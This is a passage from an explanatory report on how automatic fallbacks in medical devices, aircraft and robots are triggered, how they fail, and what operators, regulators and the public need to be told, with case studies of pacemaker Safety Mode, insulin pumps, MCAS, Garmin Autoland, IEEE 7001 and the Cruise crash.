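Early replacements may make up a large part of the injuries. Under US reporting rules, an injury can count as serious because the patient needed surgery to prevent lasting harm, even if the surgery went well. Replacing a pacemaker in Safety Mode could therefore count as a serious injury, although the FDA gives no breakdown that would confirm it.

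Boston Scientific says that the first two patients who died were pacemaker-dependent and that their devices had entered Safety Mode in an "ambulatory setting", meaning outside a clinic. The company still reported only those two deaths in autumn 2025, so the other two must have been added to the count between then and March 2026. The FDA's notice on the first recall listed 832 injuries. That number had roughly tripled by March 2026, but the recall had also widened, and publicity tends to produce more reports. These figures do not give the rate at which Safety Mode harms people. There is also no count of patients whom Safety Mode kept alive after their processor actually failed, which would have to be weighed against the harm.

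### Insulin pumps that stop on a false alarm

An occlusion is a blockage in the tube or needle that carries insulin from a pump into the body. When a pump detects signs of one, it sounds an alarm and stops. If there is a blockage, stopping does the patient almost no harm, because the insulin was not arriving anyway, and it prevents pressure from building up and releasing a large dose when the blockage clears. If the alarm is false, stopping cuts off insulin that the patient was receiving.

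This happened with the Tandem Mobi, a small pump whose software can adjust insulin automatically. Newsroom America (2026), citing an FDA announcement of November 2026, reports that some of these pumps give occlusion alarms when nothing is blocked. The pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. As of 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The company advised customers to stop using the affected pumps and sent new instructions to owners of the others. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists the recall as Class I.

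If the user is awake and hears the alarm, she can reverse this fallback in seconds, which makes it far milder than Safety Mode. Someone with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin of her own, and pumps generally use only fast-acting insulin, so she has no slow-acting insulin in reserve. If she sleeps through the alarm, her glucose can rise for hours. Repeated false alarms make her more likely to ignore one or respond late, as with the supervisor who clears forty unnecessary stops in a morning.

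An earlier fault in the same pump involved the motor that makes it vibrate during alarms. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care Issues Correction for Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2025) explains that the software checks the electric current through this motor. When the current appeared to be out of range, the pump issued a "Malfunction 12" alert, stopped insulin and became unusable. It also disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the user lost her glucose readings from the pump just when she needed to watch them. In some cases, the motor had not failed. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025, and Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that more than 17,700 pumps were affected. A free software update corrected the problem.

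It is reasonable to react to a broken vibration motor, because a pump that cannot alert its user is dangerous. But the Mobi can also make sounds, and a pump with one working alert is probably safer than no pump. Tandem's plan for a related fault in another model, the t:slim X2, is closer to relying on the alert that still works. A speaker failure in that model could stop the insulin, and the FDA says Tandem will release software that detects the failure earlier and adds persistent vibration alerts.

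### When automated insulin delivery returns to manual mode

Automated insulin systems have a gentler fallback. When they lose the information they need, they return to manual mode, in which the pump keeps delivering insulin at preset rates and the user makes the adjustments. This is more work for the user, who may give up on the automation if it happens often.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, was the first such system on the market. It left its Auto Mode if it lost reliable sensor data, if the user did not enter a finger-prick reading when asked, or if glucose stayed too high for too long. It also left Auto Mode after delivering insulin at its maximum or minimum rate for several hours, which could mean that the sensor was wrong or the tube had come out. Before switching to manual mode, it could deliver a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes while the user dealt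 with the problem.

In the main trial (Bergenstal et al., 2016), 124 participants spent about 87% of the time in automatic mode over three months. Everyday use was lower. Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults at a diabetes clinic, whose time in automatic mode fell from 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth. About 30% had stopped using it by then. When Messer and colleagues (2020) asked why, the young people mostly complained about finger-prick calibrations, the number of alarms and the time needed to manage the system.

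Later systems return to manual mode less often. Brown and colleagues (2019) gave 112 people Tandem's Control-IQ for six months, and they spent a median of 90% of the time in automatic mode. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) analysed a year of data from 9,010 Control-IQ users and found a median of 94%. The sensor Control-IQ uses does not need routine finger-prick calibration, which removes one of the main reasons for leaving automatic mode.

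A user at 51% spends almost 12 hours a day without automation, while one at 94% spends less than an hour and a half. This comparison exaggerates the improvement. Berget and colleagues followed young people, who tend to have more difficulty with these systems, and counted those who gave up. The large Control-IQ study used data from people who had kept using the system for a year, so it leaves out those who gave up early. The percentages also do not show how often the system left automatic mode, because one eight-hour exit lowers the percentage as much as sixteen half-hour exits but interrupts the user far less.

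### When false activations outnumber real ones

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false activations if the danger is rare. Suppose a fault occurs 100 times per million device-years (a million devices used for one year each), and the monitor detects 99 of these faults but also activates the fallback falsely 1,000 times. Each device then has one false activation every 1,000 years on average. If the device tests itself once a day, that is about one false result in 365,000 tests.

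There are then 99 true activations and 1,000 false ones, so the share that is real is

99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Let *B* be the average harm that a true activation avoids and *C* the average harm that a false one causes. The fallback does more good than harm when 99 × *B* > 1,000 × *C*, or when *B* is more than about ten times *C*. The frequencies are invented, but the same formula works with real ones.

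A factor of ten is easy to reach if a false activation only means an unnecessary alarm, but much harder if it means surgery. If every real processor failure in pacemaker-dependent patients would be fatal without Safety Mode, and Safety Mode would save every patient in whom it starts, it would save 99 lives per million device-years. It would then prevent more deaths than it causes as long as fewer than about 1 in 10 false activations were fatal. If a batch of bad batteries raises the number of false activations to 10,000, that limit drops to about 1 in 100. A defect in a different part can therefore make a rule harmful even if it was clearly worth having when the regulator approved it.

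Better detection would hardly change the result, since there is only one more real fault to find. Reducing false activations matters much more. Suppose that before acting, the device runs a second check that removes 90% of the false activations but also 5% of the true ones. About 94 true activations and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The second check misses five faults and avoids 900 false activations, so it is worthwhile unless *B* is more than about 180 times *C*. If *C* is the harm of a brief alarm and *B* is the loss of a life, designers should probably leave the second check out.

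The formula compares the fallback with doing nothing, but designers usually have other options. When an insulin tube is blocked, most of the benefit comes from the alarm, because the user has to replace the tube. Stopping the pump adds a little protection against a sudden dose, but it causes nearly all the harm when the alarm is false. Tandem could consider a pump that sounds the alarm and, if nobody responds, cautiously tries to deliver insulin again. Tandem would need to test how much insulin a real blockage might then release. Pump records would help show how often the first alarm was wrong.

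## What operators need to be told: two aviation cases

An insulin pump user can restart delivery after a false alarm only if she knows that the pump has stopped and how to restart it. Almost everyone agrees that operators should be told this much, but there is disagreement about how much they also need to understand about the automatic function that acted. That disagreement has been fiercest in aviation.

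One side, including many pilots' unions, holds that operators must know about every function that can take control from them. A pilot who has never heard of a function cannot suspect it when the aircraft does something odd, so she may spend the little time she has looking for a fault elsewhere.

The other side points out that an airliner has dozens of automatic functions, most of which pilots will never notice. Explaining every function takes training time and gives them details they cannot use at the controls. Pilots would do better with a drill for the symptom, such as switching off the trim motor if the trim wheel keeps turning by itself, whatever the reason. Such a drill can also work for causes that nobody foresaw.

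In November 2018, a month after the first crash of a 737 MAX, Boeing vice-president Mike Sinnett told American Airlines pilots that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information. He doubted that knowing about the software involved in the crash would have changed the outcome. The pilots replied that they deserved to know what was on their aircraft.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engine housings produce extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity. The control column then feels lighter near a stall than certification rules allow. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

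The final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT (2019), describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS started when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and one angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold.
2. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, which took a little over 9 seconds.
3. It stopped if the pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control column.
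4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it started again if the sensor reading was still high.

MCAS intervened automatically to make the aircraft handle as the rules required. It was not strictly a fallback, because it did not respond to a failure or move the aircraft to a safer state. But it had a trigger, an override and an exit condition, and it acted without a command from the pilots, so it raises the same question as a fallback about what to tell them.

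Each of the aircraft's two flight control computers read only the sensor on its own side, and the active computer alternated from one flight to the next. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, and each correction allowed MCAS to start again. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. A pilot who restores only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees ends each cycle a degree further nose-down, and a cycle can take less than 20 seconds. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

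Another override had changed without the pilots' knowledge. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed this cut-out because it had to work as the aircraft approached a stall, when a pilot may well be pulling back. A crew with years of experience on earlier 737s would have expected pulling back to stop the trim.

### What Boeing told pilots and the FAA

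MCAS appeared in the pilots' operating manual only in a list of abbreviations. Boeing had first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and a high g-load was one of its two triggers. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In March of that year, the FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual after Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked it to, saying that MCAS would operate far outside normal flight.

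The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

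Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short. According to the House of Representatives' transport committee (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The committee also published minutes of a 2013 meeting that show Boeing staff expected more certification and training work if they emphasised MCAS as a new function. This makes it hard to believe that Boeing left MCAS out purely to spare pilots the detail, though the overload argument could still be right.

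The manual also described an alert that did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing's supplier had made it depend on an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already had a drill for, and would respond within about four seconds. By then the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. The committee reported that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator, long enough for the stabiliser to move the full 2.5 degrees, and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but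 not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off speed and altitude warnings and the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, so the crews had to identify the runaway stabiliser among several other apparent problems.

### Whether the symptom drill was enough

The best evidence for the drill comes from the same Lion Air aircraft's flight the evening before the crash. The aircraft had the same sensor fault, and its crew, also untrained on MCAS, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit could watch the instruments and think while the other two flew.

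The drill fitted MCAS badly, though, because the checklist was for a stabiliser that moved continuously, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped when the pilot trimmed and then began again. A crew comparing the symptom with the checklist could reasonably have decided that they had a different problem.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded quickly and much alike when an emergency occurred in the form they practise, but their responses were slower and varied more when it came unexpectedly. A drill that works in training may therefore work much less well when the emergency appears in an unfamiliar form.

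Pilots had a better version of the drill by the time of the second MAX crash. In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions that described repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The instructions did not name MCAS, but Boeing did so a few days later. On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. The crew switched off the electric trim about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. But the aircraft was flying fast with the stabiliser far out of position, and the air loads were too great for the crew to turn the trim wheel by hand. They eventually switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

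Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had a central part in it but objected that they had written too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. The crew had been told about the hazard and had found the right switches, which cut power to the trim motor, but these worked only if the crew first brought the nose back up with the electric trim and controlled the speed. Boeing's bulletin mentioned trimming first, but only in a note. A drill is incomplete if it omits the conditions under which it stops working or puts them where a busy crew will miss them.

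The FAA did not regard the drill as a lasting solution either. In December 2018, it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software change.

### Changes to the software, training and law

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. In the new software, the computers compare the readings from both sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight and a light alerts the crew. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft. Pilots must practise an MCAS activation and manual trimming in a simulator, and the runaway-stabiliser checklist now also covers stabiliser movement that is merely inappropriate for the flight conditions.

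Most of the safety gain probably comes from the software, since a function that acts only once and that the pilot can override needs less explanation. This partly supports the case for keeping manuals short.

Congress nevertheless required disclosure in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers of transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, must give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. They must also report newly discovered information and changes made during development. The FAA must ensure that flight manuals describe how such a system operates and what pilots should do if it fails or behaves abnormally. A drill alone is therefore not enough, but the Act does not specify how detailed the description must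 be. It also does not cover the smaller aircraft in the next case.

### The King Air landing of 20 December 2025

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is a full fallback. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode engaged automatically to bring the aircraft down to thicker air, and then Autoland also engaged automatically. The pilots were conscious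 but left Autoland on, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

This was a false activation if the danger is defined as an incapacitated crew, but the loss of pressure was real and could have incapacitated the pilots. Buffalo River says the pilots considered the icing, the mountains, the cloud and the unexplained pressure failure, and used their emergency authority as pilots in command to leave the system engaged while they monitored it. It also mentions the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The pilots could not, for instance, choose the airport themselves and let the system keep flying.

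In its report on the landing, The Air Current, an aviation news service, said the pilots had not spoken publicly, so their reasons are known only through their employer. Independently of the employer, fire officials said nobody needed medical treatment, according to AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots. Dashcam video shows both occupants had left the aircraft by themselves.

The crew probably had time to cancel. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains that after automatic activation, Autoland waits two minutes before manoeuvring, and that the emergency descent goes to 15,000 feet by default. Descending from 23,000 feet at an assumed 4,000 feet a minute takes another two minutes, which gives about four minutes in all. A pilot can also cancel at any time after that by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button. Unlike in the car takeovers,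 what the pilots knew about the system mattered more than how much time they had.

Even the published accounts of the trigger differ. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's notice, Autoland starts once the descent reaches its set level, unless someone has deactivated the descent mode. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that the system first checks whether the pilot responds. The two-minute delay may be that check. Still, a pilot who has read only the notice could conclude that she has to switch the descent mode off to prevent Autoland, while one who has read the overview might expect any input to show that she is awake.

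Inactivity can also trigger Autoland. According to King Air Magazine, if nobody touches a Garmin control on the King Air 200 for 20 minutes, a message appears. After another minute, the message turns amber and a chime sounds. Thirty seconds later, it turns red and the Autoland sequence begins.

#### "Pilot incapacitation" on the radio

Autoland broadcast that the King Air had suffered "pilot incapacitation", because its programmed messages include those words whether or not anyone is incapacitated. Buffalo River blamed the broadcasts for early reports that its pilots had been unable to fly. A pilot who had just taken off nearby told AIN that he heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently wearing an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The tower controller still told other traffic that the King Air had no radio.

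While Autoland is active, a conscious crew can transmit only on the emergency frequency. The Civil Aviation Authority notes that when someone presses the talk button, the system transmits on that frequency and holds back its own messages for at least 30 seconds. The Air Current reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the King Air's crew saying they could use only that frequency. Someone else on the radio said the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change it.

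Autoland may not have caused the communication problem. In a statement published in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA said the aircraft landed after the pilot lost communication with air traffic control. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the FAA placed the activation after that loss. If so, something other than Autoland interrupted contact first, perhaps putting on masks. A simple "crew conscious" button that changed the broadcast would have helped in either case.

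#### What the flight manual left out

The Air Current examined the FAA-approved flight manual supplement on Autoland for King Air pilots. The supplement restricts Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation" and prohibits its use in normal operations. It describes how the system works only in general terms. It covers faults that might appear before departure or after an accidental activation, but includes little that would help a pilot supervise a real one.

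The most serious omission is that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and climb away (go around). If a lorry is on the runway, a monitoring pilot has to recognise the danger, disconnect the system and fly the aircraft herself, close to the ground. She can prepare for this only if she knows about the limit. The Civil Aviation Authority had published it 14 months before the landing, in a notice for airports, controllers and pilots in Britain, but it was missing from the document that an American King Air pilot would normally consult.

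Autoland has other limits that matter nearly as much. It does not detect other aircraft, respond to the collision-avoidance system, or change course when a controller asks. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. Some limits depend on the software version. The FAA's overview, which describes the aircraft certified in 2020, says the system does not check notices about closed runways, but the British notice says recent versions can read digital notices. A pilot who flies two King Airs may need to know which version each has.

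Manufacturers offer videos, online courses and briefing sheets, but The Air Current could not determine whether any operator had written formal training or procedures for pilots who stay conscious during an activation.

### Certification for an incapacitated crew

These gaps follow from an assumption made during certification. Garmin designed Autoland after a Learjet crashed in South Dakota in 1999, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The cabin had lost pressure, and the pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, told The Air Current that the company treated an activation as "post-catastrophic". *Emergency Autoland*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, similarly compares an activation with an aircraft that flies on until its fuel runs out.

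Because of this assumption, regulators required less reliability. Automatic landing systems on airliners, which crews use routinely in fog, have two or three of each critical part. Airliner designers usually aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Straub argued that such a standard would have made Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. The FAA and EASA broadly accepted this, though neither Garmin nor the FAA would specify which requirements the regulators relaxed.

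The reasoning is sound for an unconscious crew but weaker for a conscious one. Let *q* be the chance that Autoland fails to land safely, and *p* the chance that the people on board would crash without it. Autoland reduces the risk whenever *q* < *p*. With no pilot able to fly, *p* is close to 1, so even a fairly unreliable system would save most aircraft that would otherwise crash. Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 1 in 100,000 with two healthy pilots on an ordinary day, and *q* is 1 in 1,000. Leaving Autoland on would then make a crash 100 times more likely.

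The King Air's crew were in an unusual situation, and their *p* included the chance that an oxygen mask would fail and leave them unconscious. They may well have chosen correctly. But pilots cannot make this comparison properly unless someone has told them roughly how reliable the system is and what it cannot do. Pilots can also cancel the system and switch it on again later. AOPA's *Hands off* describes an on-screen message that explains how to reactivate Autoland after a disconnection. Garmin provided the message in case a passenger disconnects Autoland by mistake.

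Garmin focused mostly on passengers. Straub said one of the company's biggest worries was frantic passengers doing things they should not, so the designers provided a touchscreen for talking to controllers that keeps passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. Passengers should be told to leave that button alone, but pilots need to know exactly where it is.

### One activation in a fleet of 2,500

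More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by 14 October 2026, according to Garmin (2026), roughly three times the British notice's mid-2024 figure of more than 800. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system is available on more than 15 models and that nearly 250 aircraft received it as a retrofit, as this King Air had.

Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts one recorded real-world activation, the King Air's. A single success is very weak evidence of reliability, because it rules out only success rates below 5% at 95% confidence. Garmin's flight tests are far better evidence. No real emergency has yet tested the system in the situation for which regulators approved it, when nobody on board can fly.

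The FAA announced an investigation after the landing. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to a statement reposted in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*, a thread on an Italian aviation forum. Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026. The FAA told The Air Current that follow-up could include new training and procedures. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that Garmin said it is learning from the event and that the system performed as expected. Both statements can be true, since the software did what its designers intended in a situation they had not thought much about.

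### Experiments on showing what automation is doing

Unlike accidents, experiments can separate the effect of information from everything else that happened, at least for information shown on a display while the automation is working.

Koo and colleagues (*Why did my car just do that?*, 2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator whose car sometimes braked by itself to avoid a hazard. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some neither. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove badly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the messages most. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. Drivers seem to benefit mainly from hearing the reason, perhaps because they can already feel the car braking.

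There is limited support for the fear that more information will overload operators. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had 30 people supervise a group of unmanned vehicles using software that recommended plans. The display showed the plan alone, the plan with its reasons, or the plan with its reasons and the predicted outcome. People made better decisions with more information, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures indicated a higher workload. A review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, first published in 2022, similarly found that more transparency generally improved performance and awareness of the situation without adding to mental workload.

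More information does not always help operators, though. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016), 60 people guided a convoy with software that suggested route changes, some of which were wrong. Showing the software's reasons made people less likely to accept a bad suggestion. Also showing the age of each piece of information raised that likelihood again. The extra detail was true and relevant, but people had trouble interpreting it.

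Operators may also miss information that is on the display. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that the pilots often failed to notice displayed changes in the automation's mode.

Most of these experiments concern people who are judging a recommendation and know that the automation is part of the test. A crew surprised by MCAS had a harder task. The results support showing the reason for an activation on the display and leaving out details that do not help the operator decide. They are weaker evidence on what to put in a manual that the operator read two years earlier. To test that, researchers could give one group of pilots a symptom drill and another the same drill with a short description of the function, then surprise both groups with a fault several months later.

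### A minimum list for operators

Both sides of the dispute can probably agree that an operator should know a fact about a fallback if it could change what she does. By this test, a pilot should know that Autoland has no go-around, because she will then watch the runway and keep a hand near the disconnect button. She doesn't need to know the code that calculates Autoland's route.

When a system acts by itself, the operator has to work out what has started (the trigger), what will happen next (the behaviour), whether the system can handle the situation (the limits), how to stop it (the override) and when it will end (the exit).

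| What the operator needs | MCAS in 2018 | Autoland on the King Air |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One high angle-of-attack reading, with flaps up and autopilot off | The button, loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight or long inactivity |
| Behaviour | Moves the nose down for up to 9 seconds and can repeat | Picks an airport, lands and announces "pilot incapacitation" |
| Limits | Cannot recognise a faulty sensor | No go-around, no avoidance of other aircraft, no landing without GPS |
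| Override | Trim switches stop it briefly, cut-out switches stop it for good, pulling the column does not | The autopilot disconnect button cancels everything at once |
| Exit | Ends when the reading falls, but can restart 5 seconds after the pilot trims | Ends with the aircraft stopped on the runway, or when the pilot cancels |

Each entry should state any consequences that are not obvious. After using the MCAS cut-out switches, the pilot had to trim by hand, which could be impossible at high speed. The delivery robot's supervisor should know that if she cancels a stop, she will have to steer by camera, with a position estimate she can't trust.

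The list would fit on one page for most fallbacks, but reviewing many of these pages takes time. If each pilot spends ten minutes a year on each function, an airline with 1,000 pilots spends about 167 hours a year on one function and nearly 6,700 hours on forty. Each pilot would spend almost seven hours reviewing all forty, and will have forgotten some of the material by the end. The objection about overload is a good reason to rank functions by how much harm they could do and how little time they leave to respond. A function that can move the stabiliser repeatedly belongs at the top, while one that adjusts cabin lighting can stay in the technical manual.

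The display can cover part of the list, so training doesn't have to cover all of it. The display can show the trigger and the current action when they matter, as in "descending: cabin pressure lost", along with what comes next and how long the pilot has to cancel. Limits are harder to learn in an emergency, so she needs to know them beforehand. Both training and the display should cover the override. She should also have practiced using it, because knowing which button to press doesn't ensure that she can find it while wearing an oxygen mask.

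Other audiences need different lists, and the IEEE's transparency standard, 7001, sets graded requirements for each audience. A company can check its list for operators cheaply by starting the fallback in a simulator without warning, pausing the simulation after ten seconds, and asking the operator what started the fallback, what it will do next and how she would stop it. If trained operators often get one of these questions wrong, the company should rewrite the corresponding entry or redesign the function.

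## What regulators, investigators, bystanders and the public need to be told

Most people affected by a fallback cannot control the system. Someone who finds a delivery robot stopped across the pavement mainly wants to know whether it is about to move. The official who approved the robot needs the numbers in the rule that activates the fallback, and an investigator needs to know what the software measured in the seconds before a collision. The technical standard IEEE 7001-2021 grades what an autonomous system discloses to each of these people.

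### Five audiences in IEEE 7001

IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists five audiences for transparency: users, the public, the people who certify a system, investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft standard they helped write, which defines transparency as passing on honest information relevant to the causes of a system's actions, in a form meaningful to the audience. The draft has a separate transparency scale for each audience, from 0 (none) to 5.

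| Audience | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1: a manual on how the system behaves in different circumstances. 2: an interactive version | 3: an answer to "why did you just do that?" 4: an answer to "what would you do if…?" |
| Public and bystanders | 1: the system identifies itself as a machine | 2 and above: warnings, and information about the data it collects |
| Certifiers | 1 and 2: a specification, and evidence of how the designers tested the system | 3: a simulation. Above that: possibly source code and everything needed to repeat the tests |
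| Accident investigators | 1: a recording of the surroundings. 2: a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements | 3: a standard format that includes the main decisions. 4: the reasons for them. 5: tools for viewing the log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management. 2: an ethical risk assessment | 3: a process of ethical governance. 4: complete audit trails |

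The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system already offered and deliberately made the higher levels harder to reach. In 2021, few robots could answer a user who asked why they had done something. A language model can now produce a fluent answer, but the definition also requires honesty, so a plausible but invented explanation of why the robot stopped would not count.

Before building a system, a company can use the standard to write a specification, which states the levels each audience should get and why. Once the system exists, someone can write an assessment of the levels it reaches, with the evidence for each. Winfield and colleagues give an invented specification for a hospital cleaning robot that requires level 3 for accident investigators. Levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary, according to the specification, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. In their example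 of an assessment, a talking teddy bear reaches level 2 for investigators, but only because an earlier risk review had led its designers to add a data recorder.

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so level 3 includes level 2, but the levels for users are not. Comparing a specification with an assessment therefore takes more than subtracting one number from another. Suppose the delivery robot's specification requires levels 1 and 3 for users, and the assessment finds a screen that explains each stop (level 3) but no manual (level 1). The highest level matches, but the supervisor still lacks the required manual.

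A claim to comply with IEEE 7001 means very little on its own, because under the draft standard a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. A robot with a camera that records its surroundings would comply even with no other disclosure. Winfield and colleagues call a claim without levels misleading and want companies to state the level for every audience.

### The delivery robot's stop rule

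The standard is deliberately general, so someone has to work out what it requires of each fallback. The table does this for the robot that stops when its position error exceeds 0.5 metres for 2 seconds. It divides the public into people near the robot and everyone else, because the two groups need different information.

| Audience | What they get | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (user) | Which reading caused the stop, what the robot will do next, how to cancel | In training and at every stop | Short manual and a message beside the camera picture |
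| People nearby | That the robot has stopped by itself, whether it may move again, whom to call | While it is stationary | Lights, a spoken message and a printed phone number |
| Wider public | That the robot stops when unsure of its position, and how often this happens | Every few months | A page on the company's website |
| Certifier | The full activation rule, test results and known ways the position estimate can fail | Before approval and before each change | Technical file and simulation |
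| Accident investigator | The event record, and the version of the rule in force that day | As soon as possible after a collision | Log with a tool for viewing it |
| Lawyer or expert witness | The investigator's findings, the risk assessment, and who approved the rule | During a claim or trial | Documents with an audit trail |

Bystanders have the least time and the least interest in the details. Blind pedestrians can't see lights, so a robot also has to use speech. It should warn people before it starts moving, because someone may be squeezing past. Messages also need careful wording, as Autoland's broadcasts of "pilot incapacitation" showed.

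Firefighters and paramedics do not fit neatly into any of the five audiences. Like bystanders, they neither bought nor operate the machine, but they may have to reach under it. They need to know beforehand how to make sure it stays still, which a website explaining how often it stops will not tell them.

### What Article 13 gives to deployers

The EU AI Act focuses on a different audience, the deployer, such as a supermarket chain that buys delivery robots from their provider and runs them. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

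The instructions must cover, among other things:

- the system's purpose, its accuracy, and circumstances that could affect its accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures for human oversight under Article 14
- any changes to the system that the provider planned when it first assessed whether the system met the Act's requirements
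- maintenance, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

Article 15 of the Act, on robustness, mentions "fail-safe plans", but Article 13 does not mention fallbacks. A provider would still find it difficult to write complete instructions without describing a stop that can block a pavement, because that is a foreseeable risk. The planned changes in Article 13's list are probably changes such as scheduled updates or continued learning, so a provider could not rely on that item to cover a momentary switch to a fallback state. Article 13 does not require exact thresholds.

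Article 13 also does not require anyone to inform pedestrians, journalists or the fire service. Like Article 14, it has not yet taken effect and will not apply directly to machinery.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

The best-documented case of a company failing to explain a fallback involves Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) owned. Its cars had nobody at the wheel and no remote driver watching continuously. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

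Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what its car had done, and published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that version with other material to produce a fuller timeline.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
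| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
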